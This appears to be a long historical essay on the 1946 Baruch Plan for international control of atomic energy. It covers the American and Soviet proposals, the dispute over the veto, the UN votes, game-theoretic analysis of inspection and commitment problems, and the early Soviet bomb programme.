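The first draft contained little about stages, the order in which each side would disclose, open up and disarm. The consultants feared that a timetable would imply distrust and make the plan look too American. Acheson's committee insisted on one, so they added a general outline:

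1. During the talks, the United States would release enough theory for other delegations to understand the proposals.
2. Once governments had ratified a treaty and the Authority was ready to start, the United States would give it the information it needed for its first tasks, beginning with control of raw materials.
3. The Authority would receive information about weapons later, when it took up research on explosives.

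The consultants left the transfer of American plants and stockpiles to negotiation. In the letter accompanying the report, Acheson's committee said that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage but that its own government would decide when, and nobody suggested a date.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept most of this. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a short history from the Energy Department's scientific information office, his one major change concerned enforcement. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, the speech he gave to the UNAEC on 14 June, asked for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He listed five offences:

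- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

The consultants had deliberately left punishment out of the plan. Conant had told them it was a matter for the Security Council, and they did not want to suggest that they expected the Soviet Union to cheat. One of them described how a violation might unfold in an imaginary country called Ruritania. Its ruler sends soldiers to seize the Authority's plant, and needs about a year to make a bomb. When the other members get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, they go to war with conventional weapons, and the plant is the first target they bomb. In this story the plan gives governments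 warning, and they decide for themselves how to respond.

Baruch thought a warning alone was not enough and considered penalties indispensable, according to *The New World* (1962), Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the American atomic programme. He estimated that a warning would give three months to a year's notice, and believed the public should know how little that was worth. He may also have wanted the atomic agreement to be as strict as possible because Byrnes had refused to let him propose disarmament covering all weapons. Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, the heads of the Army and Navy, doubted that penalties would work or that other countries would accept them, while Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces favoured them.

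Baruch's second change followed from the first. A permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to shield itself or an ally from punishment, so Baruch asked all five to give up the veto, but only over punishment for atomic violations. He argued that the time between a violation and a usable bomb would be too short for a long debate. Growing distrust of Moscow also influenced the proposal, since Soviet delegates had used the veto often in the first months of the United Nations.

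His third change gave private industry a larger role in mining. The consultants had wanted the Authority to operate every uranium mine. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, thought this impractical, and mining executives lobbied against it. John Hancock, a banker on the team, added that a country whose mines produced uranium only as a by-product would never hand them over. Baruch therefore used a vaguer word, asking for "dominion" over raw materials, and let the details depend on the type of deposit. The Americans later explained in a memorandum that the Authority would own all uranium and thorium once it was mined, but that governments and companies could mine it under supervision.

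In other fields, Baruch was less open to national and private activity than the consultants had been. He told the commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure, and he put more emphasis on licences and free access for inspectors.

Baruch also gave prominence to an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium, which the joint declaration of November 1945 had already suggested. The consultants had then made raw materials the Authority's first job and included a survey in it. Some accounts nevertheless treat the survey as Baruch's own addition.

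Baruch was no more specific than the consultants about the order of disclosure. The United States would immediately release what delegates needed to understand its proposals, but anything further would have to wait for a ratified treaty. Everyone would first have to agree on a control system, put it into effective operation and set the punishments for violations. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority full information about making them. Baruch gave no timetable. Truman wrote to him in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

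### Gromyko's answer

Gromyko replied on 19 June with two proposals. One, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), called on governments to ban atomic weapons first. They would promise not to make, keep or use the weapons, and within three months would destroy all existing bombs, finished or unfinished, which only the United States had. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators severely.

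Gromyko's second paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission*, proposed that the UNAEC set up two committees. One would recommend ways of exchanging scientific information, and the other would study how to enforce the ban, including by sanctions. Gromyko did not comment directly on most of Baruch's speech, but he rejected any weakening of the veto.

| | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
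|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty creating the Authority, which starts with raw materials | A convention banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposal after the control system is working; no date | Destruction within three months |
| Scientific information | Enough to follow the talks at once, the rest in steps after ratification | A committee recommends how to exchange it |
| Dangerous plants | Under the Authority's management | In national hands |
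| Checking for violations | International management, licences, and inspectors with free access | A committee studies the methods |
| Punishment | Penalties fixed in the treaty, with no veto | National laws; a committee studies sanctions; the veto stays |

Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first, and this disagreement was a major reason the talks failed. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and plants to outsiders while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed on how to detect a secret Soviet programme.

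Baruch had already argued against a simple ban when Gromyko proposed one, on the grounds that earlier promises to renounce weapons had failed when nothing backed them up. Gromyko instead cited existing agreements against the use of certain weapons as a precedent. The political scientist Joseph Nogee, in *Soviet Policy Toward International Control of Atomic Energy* (1961), judged that Gromyko had offered a few principles and some committees but no real plan, and that he was deliberately vague about control. That is a fair description of Gromyko's position in June 1946, but Baruch was equally vague about when the United States would give up its bombs, the question that most concerned Moscow.

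### Was the veto worth a fight?

Several prominent Americans thought Baruch was pressing the wrong issues. Acheson believed that the clauses on punishment would add nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviets reject it. Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote to Truman in July 1946 that the veto question was irrelevant and "should never have been raised". His words reached the public in September through newspaper reports such as *Wallace Again*.

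They reasoned that if the Soviet Union signed the treaty, then seized the Authority's plants and started making bombs, probably only war would stop it. The United States would decide for itself whether to fight, regardless of a Soviet veto or a majority vote in the Security Council. The United Nations Charter also allows countries to defend themselves against an armed attack without first getting the Council's permission. Baruch's delegation relied on this in July, when it suggested that the treaty might define some preparations for an atomic attack as an armed attack. With that clause, removing the veto would have mattered even less.

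The columnist Walter Lippmann made a different objection in the *New York Herald Tribune* in early 1947. He thought the Soviet government's main aim was to have the United States destroy its bombs and the world ban them, not to keep the veto or prevent inspection.

Baruch answered in public, sometimes angrily. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* reported that on 2 October he accused Wallace of creating "confusion and division among our people" by leaving errors about the American plan uncorrected. According to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, the two men had met to settle the matter but failed because Wallace did not accept that he had got any facts wrong. By then Truman had dismissed Wallace over his wider criticism of American policy towards Moscow.

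Baruch replied that no country that broke a promise it had freely made should be able to shield itself with a veto. In October he said that every treaty limits sovereignty to some extent, and that countries sign treaties because they gain from them. By December he was arguing that only would-be violators wanted a veto, an argument Gromyko called "light-minded".

Baruch had a reasonable case about fairness, and his rule could have mattered if a permanent member tried to protect a smaller country that broke the treaty. But he never explained how a vote would restrain a great power. He was also asking Moscow to give up a right that Washington had insisted on for itself a year earlier, when the allies wrote the Charter. The American government was not prepared then to let other countries order its forces into action, and it doubted that Congress would ever agree to that. Under Baruch's plan the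 United States would also have lost its veto over atomic punishments, but it could expect to win most votes.

### From the committee rooms to the vote

The talks stalled within six weeks. After Gromyko rejected the American proposals on 24 July, other delegates pressed him to explain his own in more detail. He replied that no country had the right to say "accept our plan or we will refuse to conclude the convention", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946). Alexandre Parodi, the French delegate, then suggested asking the commission's scientists whether effective control was possible. Gromyko said that nobody doubted the need for some kind of control.

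The scientists, including a Soviet member, answered at the start of October that they found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. They had agreed to ignore politics, and they took most of their facts from two American publications, the consultants' report and an official account of the bomb project. The Soviet scientist called the conclusions hypothetical because the information was incomplete. Their answer was one of the few texts that both sides signed, and it committed neither government to anything.

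Baruch then pushed for a decision before the end of the year, when several members' terms on the commission would expire. On 5 December he introduced a resolution containing the main American demands. On 17 December Gromyko stopped taking part in the discussion, saying he needed more time to study the resolution. Other delegations looked for softer wording that would remove the veto without mentioning it.

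Gromyko returned for the final meeting on 30 December and spoke first, in English. His main objections, which the Australian Delegation to the United Nations cabled home that evening, were that the report did not place control clearly under the Security Council, that its veto clauses amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on the weapons should have come first. He asked the commission to go through the American proposals item by item.

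He also appeared to make a concession. He said the control body's inspectors should work under their own rules, which should allow majority decisions "in appropriate cases", meaning that Moscow would not claim a veto over the daily work of inspection. Kihss reported that Baruch responded by "tersely" moving that the commission adopt the report. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much the members otherwise agreed on, but did not insist. The commission voted at 3:27 that afternoon, with ten in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

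Baruch left the post on 4 January 1947. In *Letter Accepting Resignation*, Truman told him that the result was a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The Soviet position over the following months showed that agreement was not close, although Kihss had seen the veto as the only major point still in dispute.

### The Security Council, the General Assembly and the deadlock

Some later accounts credit the Security Council with the ten-to-nothing vote. It cannot have cast it, since it had only eleven members and twelve countries took part. The confusion may come from the dates. The commission voted on 30 December, and its chairman sent the report to the Council the next day. The main votes were these:

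| Date | Body | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | UNAEC | Adopt the first report, based on Baruch's proposals | 10 for, 0 against, 2 abstentions |
| 10 March 1947 | Security Council | Send the matter back to the UNAEC for a second report | Adopted |
| 11 September 1947 | UNAEC | Adopt the second report, with detailed proposals | 10 for, Soviet Union against, Poland abstaining |
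| 17 May 1948 | UNAEC | Adopt the third report and suspend the talks | Adopted over Soviet opposition |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve the three reports | Blocked by Soviet veto |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Pass the three reports to the General Assembly | 9 for, 0 against, 2 abstentions |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the majority's plan | 40 for, 6 against, 4 abstentions |

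The UN Security Council's record shows that Gromyko began a speech to the Council in early 1947 by calling the commission's past work useful. But he described international ownership of atomic plants as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", saying it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. International ownership was central to the American plan, and no compromise on the veto would have removed his objection to it.

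The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments to the first report, and the commission rejected them. Later in 1947 the Soviet Union offered inspections of declared plants at set intervals, but it refused to accept permanently stationed inspectors and offered almost nothing on the search for hidden plants. In April 1948 the commission's majority decided that the Soviet proposals ignored existing technical knowledge and could not serve as a basis for control. Meanwhile the majority had made its own plan more detailed, and the second report contained 21 proposals on inspection procedure alone, including rules about when inspectors would need a warrant.

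The UN Security Council voted twice on the commission's reports on 22 June 1948. The United States first asked the Council to approve them, and the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal. The Council then adopted its *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948), which instructs the Secretary-General to send the reports to the General Assembly "as a matter of special concern" but does not approve them.

The majority finally won the Assembly's endorsement in November, since no country has a veto there, but the vote was not binding. During the same session the Soviet delegation had dropped its demand that the ban come first, and proposed that a ban and a control agreement take effect together. The majority rejected this because the control Moscow had in mind was still too weak.

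The Assembly also asked the UNAEC to keep meeting, which it did without progress until 29 July 1949, when its members concluded that further discussion was pointless until the great powers and Canada found some common ground. The chairman reported this to the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its bomb a month later. The six governments continued private talks that autumn, and on 25 October all but the Soviet Union published a statement of the differences. A speaker in the UN General Assembly later said it was still the best analysis of the two positions.

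### What the draft and the majority were worth

Washington wrote the first full text and so decided what the commission would discuss. Gromyko's draft convention never became the basis for discussion, and by 1947 Soviet delegates were proposing amendments to a document based on Baruch's. Three years of debate changed surprisingly little in that document. The other members even followed Baruch's revision on mines, since the commission's first report did not require the Authority to own them.

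The majority also helped the United States to blame Moscow for the failure. American diplomats could point to ten votes in the commission and forty in the Assembly, and the plan's supporters could say it was the only workable one anyone had produced. This may have helped the United States in the wider contest for international opinion. The majority came partly from the American lead in atomic energy and partly from the country's alliances, money and general standing in 1946, and no one can tell from the votes how much each contributed.

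None of this could force Moscow to admit inspectors to Soviet factories. Even without a Security Council veto, it could have declined to sign the treaty.

The majority may also have made bargaining look less necessary. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, argued in *Postwar Negotiations for Arms Control* (1961) that the Americans missed an opportunity in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed majority voting "in appropriate cases" within the control body. They could have asked which cases Moscow meant and moved the argument from the veto to the less sensitive subject of the control body's powers. Gromyko had used nearly the same words on 30 December 1946, and Baruch, who was still in charge then, had called for the vote.

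Asking would probably not have led to an agreement, given what Gromyko soon said about international ownership. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's introduction to its Soviet documents on the plan, Stalin and Molotov followed their side's position at the United Nations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Their delegates made concessions between 1946 and 1948 on voting, periodic inspection and the timing of a ban. They may have done so to avoid looking unreasonable to other governments, in which case the majority had some effect on them. But Moscow never had to carry out any of these concessions.

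## Why a temporary lead is hard to trade

The dispute over whether the United States should give up its bombs first or the Soviet Union its secrets is an example of what political scientists call a commitment problem. Two rivals would both gain from a bargain, but one has to deliver first, and nobody can make the other deliver afterwards. The bargain fails because the second side cannot credibly promise to keep its part.

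James Fearon used the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to help explain why states fight. War is costly, so two governments should prefer a settlement that reflects its likely result. But a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to ask for more later, and a rival that sees this coming may choose to fight early. Robert Powell had already applied related reasoning to weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman credit him with showing that the cost of arming, and the shift in power it brings, can lead states to arm or to attack a rival before it arms.

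A temporary monopoly creates a commitment problem for both sides. The leader promises to give up its weapons after it has got what it wanted from the follower, and the follower promises not to build any once the leader's are gone. The lead also loses value during the negotiations, since a lead with one year left is worth less than one with four.

### Monitoring that reassures one side and exposes the other

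Inspection could remove the need for trust by letting each government see at once if the other was cheating. But Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to it because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as where the bases are and how weak the army is.

Monitoring under an agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If one government needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even though both would benefit from one.

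In their formal model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches. The arming state has no reason to cheat if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the most the other side could offer the state for staying honest, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt to arm in a given period. The attempt succeeds in that period with probability λ, brings a gain of G compared with getting caught, and costs k. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next period relative to the present. The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. A more decisive weapon raises G, so τ has to rise too.

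In the model, governments could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could watch everything without learning anything else of military value. It therefore implies that fear of cheating cannot explain an arms race unless governments also fear what inspectors might learn.

Coe and Vaynman found this fear in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt British promises of protection. Yet Britain accepted limits on battleships, which foreign spies could count in the shipyards. In the 1990s, almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were of places connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security, such as his palaces. Iraq had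 suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the CIA had reportedly placed agents in the inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him.

These cases show that governments worried about what inspectors would learn. It is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome, because a government that opposes an agreement for other reasons can also object that inspectors would spy.

Under this theory, the Soviet Union in 1946 was close to the worst case for an arms control agreement. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be sharpest in closed states, where the government controls the press and the sites to be inspected hold other secrets. They also expect a limit of zero weapons, which was the Baruch Plan's aim, to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any.

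Plants that make bomb material are large, few and slow, so they are easier to inspect than the workshops where a state assembles weapons, and the American plan concentrated on mines and plants. But inspectors also had to look for hidden ones, and the UNAEC's first report asked that they have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" in every participating country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. Inspectors could have found targets for a preventive attack, for example. Full openness would also have revealed how few bombs the United States had.

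### An illustration with invented numbers

Even with perfect inspectors, the two sides would have to decide who moves first. The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of anything in 1946.

In a hypothetical 20-year period, each year of monopoly is worth +3 to the leader and −3 to the follower. Each year of an arms race is worth −1 to both, and each year of working control is worth 0 to both. Without a deal, the monopoly lasts four years and an arms race fills the other sixteen.

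| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | (4 × 3) − 16 = −4 | −(4 × 3) − 16 = −28 |
| Control works from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Follower opens up first; leader gives up its bombs after 4 years | 4 × 3 = +12 | −12 |
| Follower opens up first; leader never gives up its bombs | 20 × 3 = +60 | −60 |
| Leader disarms first; follower secretly builds bombs in 4 years | −(16 × 3) = −48 | +48 |

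Both sides prefer immediate control to no deal. The leader would be 4 points better off and the follower 28.

Now suppose that the follower has to open up first, while the leader keeps its bombs for four years. If p is the chance that the leader really hands them over, the follower should accept only if:

−12p − 60(1 − p) ≥ −28

This gives 48p ≥ 32, so p must be at least two thirds. A follower that sees a handover as a 50% chance can expect −36 points from the deal and should refuse it. It has good reason to doubt the leader's promise, because the leader gains 48 more points if it keeps its bombs for the remaining sixteen years and none if it gives them up.

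If the leader disarms first, the follower may cheat and hold a monopoly of its own for sixteen years. The leader gives up only 4 points by refusing the deal, so it should accept only if 48q ≤ 4, where q is the chance that the follower cheats. This means q must be at most one twelfth, so a leader who is 90% sure that the follower is honest should still refuse.

The leader demands much more certainty than the follower before agreeing to a deal, mainly because it has less to lose if the talks fail.

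The expected length of the monopoly matters even more. If it lasts m years, the leader gets 3m − (20 − m) = 4m − 20 without a deal, which is zero when m is five. A leader who expects more than five years of monopoly therefore prefers no deal to immediate control, even with a follower it trusts completely.

A follower could try to compensate the leader for disarming. If both sides expect a ten-year monopoly, the leader gets +20 without a deal and the follower gets −40. The follower could therefore offer the leader something else worth 25 points, such as political concessions, and both would gain. But then they would have to settle whether the compensation or the disarmament came first.

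### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is that either side might rearm after a breach. Suppose the follower could walk out when the leader failed to hand over its bombs, and then build its own in another four years. A breach would then mean eight years of the leader's monopoly and twelve years of arms race, for a total of −36 instead of −60. The follower should therefore accept the deal if the chance of a handover is at least one third.

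The ability to rearm also protects a leader that disarms first. If the leader could rebuild its bombs within a year of the follower's first bomb, it would lose 3 + 15 = 18 points if the follower cheated, instead of 48, and it could accept up to a two in nine chance of cheating. The follower would also have little reason to cheat, because one good year followed by fifteen years of arms race would give it −12 points, compared with 0 for staying honest.

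Lippmann pointed out in June 1946 that if the United States destroyed its bombs, as Gromyko proposed, it would still have the knowledge and the means to make more. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* likewise traced American superiority partly to experience that other countries could not get from documents. This weakens the American case against disarming first, and Truman's image of throwing away a gun exaggerated the loss. But the ability to rebuild helps only if the leading country detects cheating in time, and Gromyko's plan did nothing to ensure that.

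The example also assumes that control is worth the same to both sides, but Vannevar Bush argued that giving up the monopoly in one step would leave Moscow the stronger power. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, he reasoned, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. *The Manhattan Project* gives much the same explanation for Washington's refusal to surrender its bombs without adequate controls. A small disadvantage of this kind is enough to change the result. If the leader lost a quarter of a point in each year of control, it would lose 5 points over twenty years and would do better with no deal, which gives it −4.

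The example also leaves out wars, allies and elections, and it treats every year of monopoly as equally valuable. The actual monopoly seems to have been worth little as a threat, but what governments would accept depended on how much they believed it was worth.

### Wallace's "two cards"

Henry Wallace described the problem from the Soviet side in his July 1946 letter to Truman, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of Soviet scientific and technical progress on atomic energy, and American ignorance of Soviet uranium and thorium. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Yet it was asking Moscow to show both cards at once, after which Washington would decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

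Wallace exaggerated how free the United States would have been to withdraw. An American memorandum to the UNAEC that summer proposed that the treaty itself should fix the order of the steps, and when and on what conditions countries would have to give up atomic weapons. The survey of raw materials would also have covered every member's deposits.

He was right about the main point, however. The United States never set a date for the handover. The commission's majority later recommended that the UNAEC decide when one stage had ended and the next could begin, and Moscow could expect to lose that vote. A Soviet official who had read the consultants' reassurance to Americans about a breakdown had little reason to put the chance of a real handover at two thirds, or at any other high figure. Moscow also could not take back what it disclosed. American planners would still know where the Soviet mines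 were, while the United States could rebuild any bomb it had dismantled.

In his public quarrel with Baruch that October, Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had caused the impasse, according to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

Baruch put the leader's side of the problem in a speech in October 1946, asking why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament in the cause of good will". During the drafting of the plan, Acheson had argued that the United States should not give up its lead at the start, because a crisis with Moscow over an unrelated issue might wreck the agreement halfway through. In the example, the leader should refuse to go first unless it is more than 90% confident in the follower, and few people in Washington were that confident in Stalin.

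Each government could therefore reject the other's proposal honestly and reasonably, so the refusals are poor evidence that either was negotiating in bad faith. Other evidence might show that.

### What might have made the trade easier

The two sides could have exchanged smaller concessions at the same time. For example, the United States might have stopped making bombs on the day inspectors entered the first Soviet mines, then given up some of its bomb material each time they finished inspecting a region. Each side would have risked less at each step. The consultants' plan left room for this, since they wrote that the timing of American concessions might decide whether other countries accepted control but would not affect whether it worked. Wallace also wanted a treaty with a definite sequence of events.

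Matched steps were therefore technically possible in 1946 but politically difficult. The *Department of State Atomic Energy Files* record Baruch telling colleagues that Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg had been "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages. Any treaty would have needed the Senate's approval, and the stages in the American papers mainly protected American secrets.

The two sides would also have had to agree on what counted as a step. In 1947 the UNAEC could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The majority wanted to dismantle the bombs and put their nuclear fuel to peaceful use. A Soviet amendment called for destroying the weapons but did not mention the fuel. The American delegate replied that control of the fuel was the real issue, because the fuel was the hardest part of a bomb to make.

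An outside guarantor could have solved more of the problem, but no country or organisation was strong enough to force the United States to hand over its bombs. A neutral monitor might at least have protected Soviet secrets by reporting only whether it had found a violation. Coe and Vaynman think such a monitor could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security, provided both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out. The Atomic Development Authority was meant to be international in this way, but Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected in 1946 that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". Later experience in Iraq suggests that this fear was reasonable.

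Less intrusive monitoring came too late for the Baruch Plan. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded a few years later, largely because spy satellites had improved enough for each side to count the other's missile silos without sending anyone in. For the smaller, mobile missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the negotiators needed inspectors. Washington first proposed letting them go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The negotiators eventually settled for narrower inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Nothing comparable existed in 1946, and the United States did not recover its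 first photographs from a spy satellite until 1960, eleven years after the monopoly ended.

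## How the Soviet Union answered the American lead

A bargain over the bomb was possible only if the Soviet government would agree, on some terms, not to have one. Stalin's government had begun looking into a bomb in 1942, and after Hiroshima it put enormous resources into building one while its diplomats discussed international control in New York.

### The small project before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists worked on nuclear chain reactions from 1939. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb might need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235, but the German invasion in June stopped their work. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), recounts these years in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

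That October a spy in London passed Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was possible within a few years. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. In September 1942 Stalin ordered scientists to find out whether a uranium bomb was feasible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, doubted that this was the right thing to do in the middle of a war.

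Two years later Kurchatov complained to Beria that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory" compared with the colossal effort abroad. The letter appears in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994). In May 1945, after the war in Europe ended, the two men asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway thinks the whole project employed at most a thousand people in early 1945.

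By then Soviet agents had supplied a lot of information about the American bomb, and they later reported that a test was due in July. The Soviet government therefore knew for almost three years that it was behind, and did not hurry. The war with Germany explains most of this slow pace, but the request of May 1945 was still modest.

### The decisions of August 1945

At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagreed about whether Stalin thanked him, urged him to use it on Japan or merely nodded. Three members of the Soviet delegation later recalled Stalin saying, in effect, that the Soviet project would have to go faster.

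On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin gave a Special Committee authority over all Soviet atomic work. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, named Beria as chair and Kurchatov as one of the nine members. A new directorate under the committee would run the laboratories and factories. The committee was to find uranium at home and exploit deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and elsewhere, while Beria organised more spying on foreign bomb work. No other organisation could interfere with the directorate or ask about its work without special permission.

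On the evening of 25 January 1946, the day after the General Assembly created the UNAEC, Stalin met Kurchatov at the Kremlin. Kurchatov noted that Stalin told him not to bother with small-scale work or look for the cheapest methods, and to build "on a Russian scale". Stalin also promised the scientists country houses and cars.

The two efforts continued side by side:

| Date | At the United Nations | In the Soviet bomb programme |
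|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC | Stalin tells Kurchatov to spare no expense |
| June 1946 | Baruch and Gromyko present their plans | The government orders work on two types of bomb |
| December 1946 | The UNAEC adopts its first report | The first experimental reactor starts up |
| June 1948 | The Soviet Union vetoes approval of the UNAEC's reports | The first reactor for producing plutonium starts up |
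| July and August 1949 | The UNAEC gives up | The first bomb explodes on 29 August |

The Soviet order of June 1946 came a week after Baruch's speech. It covered a plutonium bomb like the one tested at Trinity and a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, according to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946).

The Soviet project was behind schedule when it tested its first bomb in 1949, though the test seemed early to Americans. Kurchatov had first promised results for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they could not meet that date. Faults shut down the plutonium reactor, and the enrichment plant produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If the plant had worked sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have used uranium instead of plutonium.

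Beria did not fully trust his scientists, and the American tests at Bikini had given him a way to check their bomb. Shortly after the Soviet test, he drove out to find Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had been one of the two Soviet observers at Bikini, and asked whether the explosion had looked like the American one.

### How the attempt at denial failed

The United States tried to deny the Soviet Union both ore and knowledge. It came closer to succeeding with ore.

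In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. It knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which would not yield much. Groves's Trust had bought up most of the known supply elsewhere. American forces had also removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviets were due to occupy. On Groves's orders, American aircraft had bombed a plant north of Berlin that made uranium metal for the German project.

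Soviet intelligence knew about the removal and the bombing, and understood their purpose. Khariton and another physicist went to Germany in May 1945 to see what was left, and found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. Kurchatov later said that this saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. Nikolaus Riehl, a key figure at the bombed plant, went to the Soviet Union and helped set up a uranium metal factory there.

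In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Most of the uranium for the early programme came from Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union eventually found as much as it needed. Uranium was more common than Groves had believed. Hardly anyone had looked for it before the war, because it had few uses.

According to official figures for 1951, more than 600,000 people worked for the Soviet atomic programme in some way. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, and over 100,000 more mined or prospected inside the Soviet Union. Gordin argues that the shortage of uranium, damaged heavy industry and the needs of civilians slowed the project, much as Groves had expected. But Stalin could take factories from occupied countries and ignore civilians' needs, which a government that feared unrest could not have done.

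Denying the Soviet Union ore therefore delayed its bomb, though nobody has a reliable figure for how long. American diplomats got little from the delay. Washington never offered Moscow ore from the Trust in return for accepting rules, and it is not obvious that a longer monopoly would have won more concessions.

Secrecy had failed before the monopoly began. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, told Soviet intelligence that some atoms in plutonium split spontaneously, which can set off the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. Soviet scientists had not known this and could not have measured it, because they had no plutonium of their own. A report based on Fuchs's information also described the Trinity device in detail, and Kurchatov and Khariton based the first Soviet bomb on it. Khariton told Holloway that they copied a design they knew about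 because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

The American government released other information itself. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The report described the methods for separating uranium and producing plutonium but left out the design of the bomb. That November, Soviet intelligence sent a physicist to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr, one of the founders of nuclear physics. According to Holloway in the Cold War International History Project bulletin, Bohr told him nothing that the Smyth Report had not already made public. Time wrote in 1947 that since the report there had been no basic secret of the bomb, only a host of technological ones.

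It is hard to say how much the Smyth Report helped, because the Soviet project had better sources on the most sensitive questions. But the report confirmed which methods had worked, and Kurchatov could show it to people who were not allowed to know about the spies. Most Soviet scientists believed that any unexplained results they received came from another group working on the same problem.

### What Stalin and Molotov told each other

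Historians have had some of Stalin's instructions to his diplomats since 2020, when cables from his personal files appeared with Holloway's Wilson Center commentary, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Most of the cables date from the last three months of 1946, when Molotov was in New York for the General Assembly and Stalin was on the Black Sea, signing himself "Druzhkov".

On 12 October Skobeltsyn, the physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. He wanted the delegation to give up its "passive defense" and be more active.

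In *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov*, sent on 27 October, Molotov (1946) sought approval for a proposal for general disarmament, starting with a ban on atomic weapons. The proposal did not mention inspection. The next day Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 29 October Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the Assembly as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

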